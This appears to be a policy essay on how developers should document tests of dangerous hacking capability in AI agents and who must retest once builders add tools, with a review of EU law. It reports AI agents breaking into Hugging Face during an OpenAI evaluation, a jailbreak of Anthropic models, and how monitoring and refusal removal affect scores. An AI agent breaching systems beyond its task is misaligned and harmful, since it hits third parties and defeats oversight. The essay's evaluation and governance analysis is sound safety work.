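In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical level "with the right tools and access", so the finding describes an agent. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

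OpenAI charted results from a configuration with wider cyber access than the default product. That is the right choice for judging what an attacker might extract, but a company building on the default product can't use the chart to estimate its own agent's score. Developers therefore have to name the configuration when they publish a result.

Tool use now triggers safeguards inside OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring has applied since 7 August to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also requires it for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it adds about 20% to the computing cost. No such monitoring was running on the model that, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the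 company had underestimated what that model could do. In effect, OpenAI had treated an informal belief that the model was not capable enough as an inability claim, without the testing that such a claim requires.

### What a usable attestation would record

A developer could follow all these policies and still not give an agent builder the facts it needs. A statement that a model "falls below the limit" does not identify which agents it covers. The attestation has to describe the test in enough detail for the builder to compare the test with its own product.

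Suppose the hypothetical developer runs a fuller test, giving the model a shell, a search engine and ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and the resulting agent solves 70 of them. The table shows what the developer could record about each test.

| Item | Original test | Fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name only | Exact version and settings |
| Score | 6% | 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 9% |
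| Tools | None | Shell and search engine |
| Scaffold | None | Named version of a retry loop; no memory between attempts |
| Budget for each attempt | Not recorded | 2 million tokens |
| Attempts at each task | 1 | 10 |
| Refusals | Not recorded | Removed by further training; remaining refusals counted separately |
| Fine-tuning on similar tasks | Not recorded | Yes, with the method described |
| Date | Not recorded | 1 December 2026 |
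| Capability limit | 20% | 20%, the share that apprentices solved with a search engine and one working day per task |
| Safety margin | 14 points, with no reason given | 10 points for later scaffolds, so the highest acceptable score is 10% |
| Conditions that void the claim | None | Extra tools, attempts, tokens or memory; further training; release of the weights; three months since the test; evidence that a new scaffold adds more than 10 points |

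A builder who read "no tools, one attempt" in the original column would already know that the score did not apply to an agent with a shell and a retry loop. The fuller column supports a claim about such an agent because even the top of the confidence interval is below the 10% ceiling.

The number of attempts needs particular care. In the fuller test, 93% of tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts. The inequality that Singh and Singh derived implies that the share unsolved after 20 fresh attempts could be as low as 0.93², or about 86.5%, so the agent might solve up to 13.5% of the tasks, which is above the ceiling. After 40 attempts, it might solve up to 25%, which is above the capability limit itself. A product that allows 40 attempts could therefore be dangerous even if its model, tools and prompt are the same as in the test. Memory is among the voiding conditions because an agent that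 learns from its failures can exceed these figures.

The attestation should also state any restrictions that the developer's safety argument relies on. One argument that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows is that a misaligned model can't cause harm because the system's design and permissions leave it no means of acting. That argument can be sound for a chat product, but it fails if another company connects the model to a shell, regardless of the model's test scores.

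A builder could object that the record is too strict. Almost every product has its own prompt and small changes to the scaffold, so an attestation that covered only an identical agent would cover almost none of them. It would be better to set maximums for tools and attempts. The builder could then reword a prompt or use fewer attempts without a new test, but would need one before adding a vulnerability scanner or allowing more attempts than the maximum.

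Testing an agent with the maximum set of tools is not completely reliable. The astronomy test by Wiedmann and colleagues suggests that removing a tool can improve an agent. If the claim also covers products with fewer tools, its margin has to allow for combinations that the developer did not test.

Developers may also hesitate to describe their best scaffold for hacking, because it is valuable and might help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve the right to redact their public reports for similar reasons, and Anthropic now discloses the existence of each redaction. The public attestation could give the score, budget, number of attempts and types of tool, while a builder with a contract could receive the full description. This would protect most of the sensitive detail, but it would work less well for an open-weight model, whose users may have no contract with the developer.

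Some of the conditions work only if somebody notices that they have occurred. The developer may never hear that a builder added memory, and the builder may never hear about a new scaffold that adds 12 points. The expiry date applies whether or not anyone notices a change. Setting it at three months is a judgement, but it fits the earlier conclusion that a 10-point margin is reasonable only if the developer retests every few months.

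### Whether bills of materials can carry the record

An AI bill of materials is a natural place for this information because it already accompanies a system's components. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have sections for AI models. In CycloneDX 1.6, a model's entry can include performance measurements, confidence intervals and technical limitations. A supplier can also attach formal claims, with evidence for and against them.

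SPDX 3.0 has fields for measurements and limitations too. It also has a general field for the date after which an item's use needs to be reassessed, which is close to the expiry date that an attestation needs. Its field for a decision threshold is less suitable than it sounds, because it holds the cut-off used to calculate a measurement, such as the confidence score at which a spam filter blocks a message, and not the level at which a capability becomes dangerous.

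Neither of these versions has a dedicated field for the scaffold used in a capability test, the number of attempts or whether refusals were removed. A developer can record all of this in free text or custom fields, which a person could read. But two developers would probably describe the same set-up differently, and a builder's software could not reliably compare either description with the builder's product. The G7 guidelines have a similar gap, since the quality of the record depends on what the developer chose to write in its description or system card.

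Adding a small set of standard fields to the formats could fix this fairly easily, but keeping the description of the finished agent accurate would be harder. Software that reads an agent's code without running it can often find the name of the model, the tools the code defines and any fixed limit on retries, but it may miss tools the agent obtains from a server after it starts. It also can't determine what a customer will connect. The ChatGPT agent of 2025, for example, could reach different data and applications depending on which services its user had linked.

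Logs of real runs fill some of these gaps by showing which tools the agent called and how many attempts it made. But an agent may have a powerful tool that it has not yet used, which the logs would not show, so the builder needs both the code and the logs. Even a complete list of parts would not show what they can do together, a limit that *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* reached with its fuller inventory.

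A signature on the record would not show that the claim was true or still applied. For example, the signature on the original 6% statement would remain valid after the builder connected a shell, because neither the statement nor the model's weights had changed.

Signed dates and conditions can prevent some mistakes. The builder's software could reject an expired attestation, or warn that the product allows more attempts than the test did. If the developer discovered a problem before the expiry date, it would need a way to withdraw the attestation, such as a public list that builders' software checks regularly. Browsers and other programs handle compromised website certificates in a similar way.

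Builders who download a model can check that its files match the ones the attestation describes. Those who use a model through the developer's servers never receive the files, so they have to trust that they are using the version the developer tested. An exact version name helps only if the developer does not change the model while keeping the name.

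## Who must re-establish the claim

When an agent builder connects a shell to an attested model, the signed claim no longer covers the product. Someone must re-establish it by testing the agent or showing that an earlier test still applies. The candidates are the model developer, the agent builder, the organisation that deploys the agent (in the hypothetical case, perhaps a bank that buys it for its staff) and an independent evaluator such as METR or AISI.

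| Candidate | Control over the assembled agent | Ability to foresee what it will do | Access to the model | Testing skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Little, though it can cut off a model it hosts | Good for common tools, poor for unusual ones | Full, including versions that do not refuse | Usually the highest | One test can serve many builders |
| Agent builder | The most | Good for its own design, often poor for attacks | Usually the same as any customer | Varies widely | Each product needs its own test |
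| Deployer | Permissions, connected data and users | Good for its own setting | The least | Usually low | Each customer needs its own test |
| Independent evaluator | None | Depends on what the others disclose | Depends on the developer's permission | High, but few people have it | Somebody has to pay for every test |

The deployer is the least suitable party to run the test. It decides what the agent can reach, but a deployer such as a bank is unlikely to employ people who can measure hacking ability. In the United States, software suppliers have sometimes pushed responsibility for managing risks onto their customers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that this can fail when the responsible party lacks practical control.

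Independent evaluators have the skill, but there are few of them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025. METR had 30, who worked almost entirely on the risks of agents. The AI Office paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while METR offered $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

An outside test can settle a dispute that the companies cannot. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read code and fix its flaws. Nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could do. The government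 lifted the directive on 30 June, after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the models' safeguards. The test did not measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

This leaves the developer and the builder as the main candidates.

### The case for the agent builder

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls an agent and can foresee what it will do should have the duty to assess it. In their experiment with planted weaknesses, the pipeline around the model produced nearly all the findings, so a test of the model alone would have missed the capability. The people who assembled the pipeline chose its tools, starting inputs and scoring method, and only they could have known what the combination would do.

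The argument draws on *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), in which Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe an "accountability horizon", meaning that each company sees little beyond the firms it deals with directly. No single company therefore has both the knowledge and the control needed to ensure that the whole product follows the rules. They conclude that responsibility should follow actual control, whatever the contracts say.

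Riegler and colleagues assign responsibility by both control and foreseeability. They consider control insufficient by itself because a developer also controls a great deal. They add foreseeability because a developer's score is only a lower bound, which someone with a better scaffold can exceed. The developer can't be the only one responsible for a capability that its own tests could not have found.

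It would still owe three things under their proposal:

- It would publish its result as a lower bound and disclose the conditions of the test.
- It would keep monitoring models that it hosts, where it can see how people use them.
- It would test especially hard before releasing weights, since it loses control afterwards.

The duty to re-establish the claim would apply to anyone who reports or relies on capability scores, including companies that build products and organisations that buy them. Riegler and colleagues do not expect criminals to comply, so they see the duty as an addition to restrictions on dangerous models. They also leave open who should pay when an agent causes harm.

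Their principle fits their own experiment better than it fits many commercial agents. They built a pipeline to find vulnerabilities, so they could easily foresee that it might find some. The hypothetical builder may have connected a shell so that office workers could process spreadsheets. The builder controls that connection but may not know how much a shell improves the model's hacking. A developer that has tested hundreds of agents could foresee the improvement more easily.

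The builder does have the advantage of knowing what its product is for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that when a system has one defined task, evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to cover, and others can reproduce their results. A general-purpose model has no such task, and its benchmark scores are often a poor guide to how it performs in real work. But an inability claim is about what someone else could make the agent do, so knowing that it was built to process spreadsheets helps only a little.

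Testing the whole agent also doesn't show which components caused the outcome, as Neumann and Singh (2026) note in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. After a bad result, such as a score of 25% for the hypothetical agent, the builder might not know whether to remove the shell, limit the retries or ask for a different model. The builder would need the developer's help to find out.

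### The case for keeping the main duty upstream

The developer usually has better testers and more experience getting the most from its model. It also has versions of the model that do not refuse requests, while a builder testing through an ordinary account could easily mistake refusals for inability.

Another reason is the cost of duplicate testing. The fuller test of the hypothetical model allowed ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, with up to 2 million tokens per attempt, or 20 billion tokens at most. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, it would cost up to $40,000, excluding staff time. If 1,000 builders each ran it, they could spend $40 million, much of it on testing nearly identical agents. A large company could easily afford its share, but a start-up might drop the product or skip the test.

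Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, count anyone who modifies another company's model as a downstream developer and explicitly include people who add scaffolding. To illustrate how many there could be, they cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. If every downstream developer had to write a safety case, there might not be enough experts to write them well or regulators to read them.

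They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both sides. Where governments regulate model developers, the rules should require them to consider how others will modify their models. A developer might have to test likely modifications, vet customers, or keep a larger safety buffer if it permits riskier changes. It might also have to tell builders when their changes are likely to exceed that buffer. This last requirement is the most useful for an inability claim because it would turn the buffer into a limit that builders could follow.

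Placing the duty on the upstream developer has weaknesses too. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can predict every modification, and a regulator might have no power to act directly against a builder that made a dangerous modification. Developers might also respond by banning useful modifications or storing large amounts of customers' data.

So they sketch a narrow duty for builders, to be introduced only if harm from modified models persists. It would apply when the original model is already regulated and the builder either knowingly made the model's safeguards much weaker or had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the developer and much better performance on tasks from a dangerous field. The builder would have to register with an authority and show that the risk is still acceptable, for example because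 the developer's safety case still holds or because the builder has added enough protection.

The sketch works well for a builder that removes refusals, but less well for one that adds tools. A builder learns that its agent performs better on dangerous tasks only by testing it, and the developer's 6% score gives the builder little reason to do so. The sketch also leaves out agents built on unregulated models, although Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could become dangerous with enough improvement. They also suggest a possible exemption for builders that remove safeguards from a model whose developer has shown it to be incapable of serious harm. If the developer tested the model without tools, the exemption would rest on the claim that the agent has put in doubt.

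Still, their idea that a builder can comply by staying within the developer's safety case is better than making one party responsible for everything. Only the builder reliably knows when the agent has changed, so it should have to show that a valid test covers the product, though it need not run the test itself. The developer should test common tool combinations once for everybody and give builders the means to test anything unusual.

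### What the law requires

EU law clearly requires companies to pass on information about their models, but its requirement to assess dangerous capability is limited. The AI Act calls the company that puts a model or system on the market its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose models must document them and tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk.

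The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. When another company builds a product on the model, the developer keeps the duties for models and that company takes on the duties for AI systems, according to PPC Land's summary of the Commission's guidance, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025).

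| Rule | Who bears the duty | Must it test for dangerous capability? | Can adding a scaffold trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | Model developer | No, it must document the model and inform builders | No |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developer | Yes | Only by causing the developer to reassess its model |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Whoever rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a system a high-risk purpose | Not specifically | In some cases |
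| Commission guidance on modified models | Whoever modifies a model with more than about a third of its original training compute | Not because of the modification alone | No, because a scaffold uses no training compute |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(5) | Manufacturer of the finished product | No, it must check that components are secure | Yes, if the law covers the product |

Article 25 comes closest to placing the duty on whoever has control. A company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The EU amended this article in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues report that the original provider must now disclose known limitations and ways the system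 fails, and give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing.

An agent builder could use this kind of access, but the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. The article also concerns systems, so a builder that starts from a bare model may have only the weaker right to information.

Hacking ability does not make a system high-risk either. That category depends on whether the system is a regulated product, is a safety component of one, or is intended for a listed area such as education or the justice system. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes such uses, so some general-purpose agents could qualify. Their builders would have to manage risks and make the agent accurate, robust and secure.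 A careful builder might test for hacking ability as part of this work, but Riegler and colleagues find no duty framed around assessing offensive capability. The Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for regulated products.

The Commission's guidance on modified models is even less likely to apply to the builder. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not say when modifying a model makes somebody responsible for it, so the Commission issued guidance on this. The basic test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this is judged case by case, but a change is presumed significant if it uses more than one-third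 of the original training compute.

In its FAQ, the Commission states the rule more narrowly: modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third threshold. Even then, they need to document only their own changes and new training data. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidance, so a builder that does no training can reasonably expect not to count as a model provider.

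Training compute is a poor measure of how much capability an agent has gained. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, simple retries improved a hacking agent far more than fine-tuning did, but the guidance would give more weight to the fine-tuning.

Riegler and colleagues also cite Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Act's main duties, as adopted, apply from December 2027. A manufacturer that builds in someone else's component, including open-source software, must exercise due diligence over it and can't pass all responsibility for the product's security back to the supplier. This rule is a good model for assigning responsibility to an agent builder, but it is meant to protect the product from attackers, and a well-defended agent could still be very good at attacking other systems.

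The revised Product Liability Directive similarly treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. The directive helps people claim compensation after an injury, so it gives builders a reason to test but does not require them to.

California's SB 53 offers no real equivalent for agent builders. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that this law and New York's RAISE Act base their heaviest duties on the developer's characteristics. Both focus on large developers, so they may miss a small company that builds a very capable agent on someone else's model. The EU's AI Act also leaves tool suppliers largely uncovered and relies mainly on contracts to make them share information.

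### Where the model ends

Whether a builder has modified a model depends on what counts as the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that "AI model" and "AI system" lack clear and consistent definitions. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and their architecture, which is the full specification of how those parameters turn inputs into outputs. They define a system as one or more models plus an interface and any other parts.

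Under these definitions, a builder changes the model by attaching a small trained adapter, but not by connecting a shell, a search engine or a memory, because all three belong to the system. The definitions are clear and match how engineers build agents, but they mean that rules about modifying models will miss most of what an agent builder does.

A regulator could try to avoid this by interpreting "capabilities" broadly. If a model's capabilities include everything it can do in a good agent, a scaffold might count as a significant change. Sun and colleagues advise against stretching a technical term this way. When a term is too narrow for a law's purpose, they recommend extending the law explicitly. For inability claims, that would mean a rule that names agents and lists which changes require a new assessment. Such a rule would be easier to follow than one that required a builder to decide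 whether its scaffold had altered a model whose weights had not changed.

Companies often sell a model together with filters and a system prompt and call the whole package a model. If the developer tested that package but the builder receives the model without the filters, a low score may reflect filters that the builder's agent lacks. The developer should therefore state in its attestation which parts it tested.

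A criminal case in China shows that a court can hold the assembler responsible without first settling these definitions. Sun and colleagues describe AlienChat, an app that used another company's language model and regularly produced sexually explicit conversations. Its two developers argued that this ability came from the model. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit, after considering how they had changed the system prompts, set the safety constraints and designed the interactions. The case concerned content the app had already produced, so it does not establish a duty to test in advance. But it suggests that the model's existing ability may be a poor defence for someone whose product elicited it.

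### Open-weight models and private agents

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, builders and independent evaluators can test the model without the developer's permission, because they can run it on their own computers and train it not to refuse. The developer also loses control of the model, which makes it much harder to justify requiring the developer to keep retesting agents after release.

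The developer should therefore do more before release, as Riegler and colleagues propose, and set a lower maximum for the tested score. After release, the builder should take over. Builders can share the work of testing by publishing tests of common scaffolds, though a published scaffold may also help attackers.

Under the AI Act, providers of free and open-source models need not supply documentation to builders if they publish the weights and basic usage information and the model does not pose systemic risk. A builder could therefore receive a small open-weight model without a capability evaluation or the usual documentation.

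Private agents, such as those a company builds for its own security team or for internal research, have no buyer to ask for an attestation. A rule that applied only to sales would have missed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, because they were not for sale.

EU law covers some internal use of AI. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. The AI Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Riegler and colleagues write that people often build a scaffold only to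 measure capability, so the duties on providers may never apply to it.

The organisation that builds a private agent usually also deploys it. That organisation should test the agent before giving it access to anything outside an isolated environment, since the danger comes from what the agent can reach. If the model's developer hosts the model, the developer can also watch for signs of a much stronger agent, such as unusually long runs of security tasks. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, people outside the organisation may not notice it.

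### The hypothetical case

The developer should first run the fuller test to replace the original attestation, because a shell and a search engine are common additions. The builder then compares its product with the tested agent, which in the earlier example scored 7%, against a ceiling of 10% and a capability limit of 20%.

| The product | What is due | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version, no additional tools, no more than ten attempts, no memory | Light check | Builder, using a version of the model that does not refuse |
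| A vulnerability scanner, memory or more attempts | Full retest | Builder supplies the agent; developer or evaluator helps run the test |
| Further training of the model | Full retest, with new elicitation | Whoever trained it, with the builder |
| Extra tools connected by the bank | Full retest, unless the builder has already tested them | The bank and the builder |
| Three months since the developer's test | New test of the common configuration | Developer |

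A light check begins with the comparison, in which the builder confirms the version, lists the tools and checks that the retry limit works. The builder then runs the agent on 100 randomly chosen tasks from the test to catch mistakes, such as a memory left on by accident. If the agent solves more than 12 of them, a full retest is due.

If the agent's true success rate is 7%, the same as the tested agent's, it has about a 2% chance of solving more than 12 tasks and causing an unnecessary retest. If its true rate is 20%, it has less than a 3% chance of passing by solving 12 or fewer. But an agent with a true rate of 15% would pass about a quarter of the time. The sample can therefore reveal a serious mistake but can't establish the claim for a new configuration. Running the sample would cost at most $4,000 at the same illustrative token price.

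For either kind of test, the developer could keep control of the weights by hosting the unrestricted model on an isolated server and letting the builder's scaffold call it for the length of the test. The builder would not have to reveal its scaffold. Both would have to protect the test tasks and results, because an agent that attempts every hacking task is a risk.

The bank has a smaller part, which is to keep the agent within the permitted tools and tell the builder before connecting another. If the bank connects one on its own, it has built a new agent and takes on the builder's duty for that change. Small additions, such as read-only calendar access, should not need a full retest if the developer has already tested tools that give the agent at least as much power.

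An independent evaluator is most useful when the score is close to the ceiling, or when the developer and the builder disagree. It is also valuable when one company fills both roles, as OpenAI does with Dots, because no second company has a reason to question the result. If the agent scores 14%, the evaluator can check the test, but if the result is correct, the inability claim no longer holds. The companies then have to rely on safeguards and provide separate evidence that those safeguards work.

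Sometimes nobody can run the test. The developer may have gone out of business, the builder may lack the skill, and the few qualified evaluators may have no time. The builder can then remove the untested additions and return to a configuration that a valid attestation covers. If it keeps them, it should not sell the agent with the old attestation, because a lack of testers is not evidence that the agent can't carry out an attack. It should tell the bank that no inability claim covers the product, and it needs some other good argument that the agent is safe enough to sell. These requirements would burden small builders more than large ones, which is a good reason for developers or governments to pay for shared tests.
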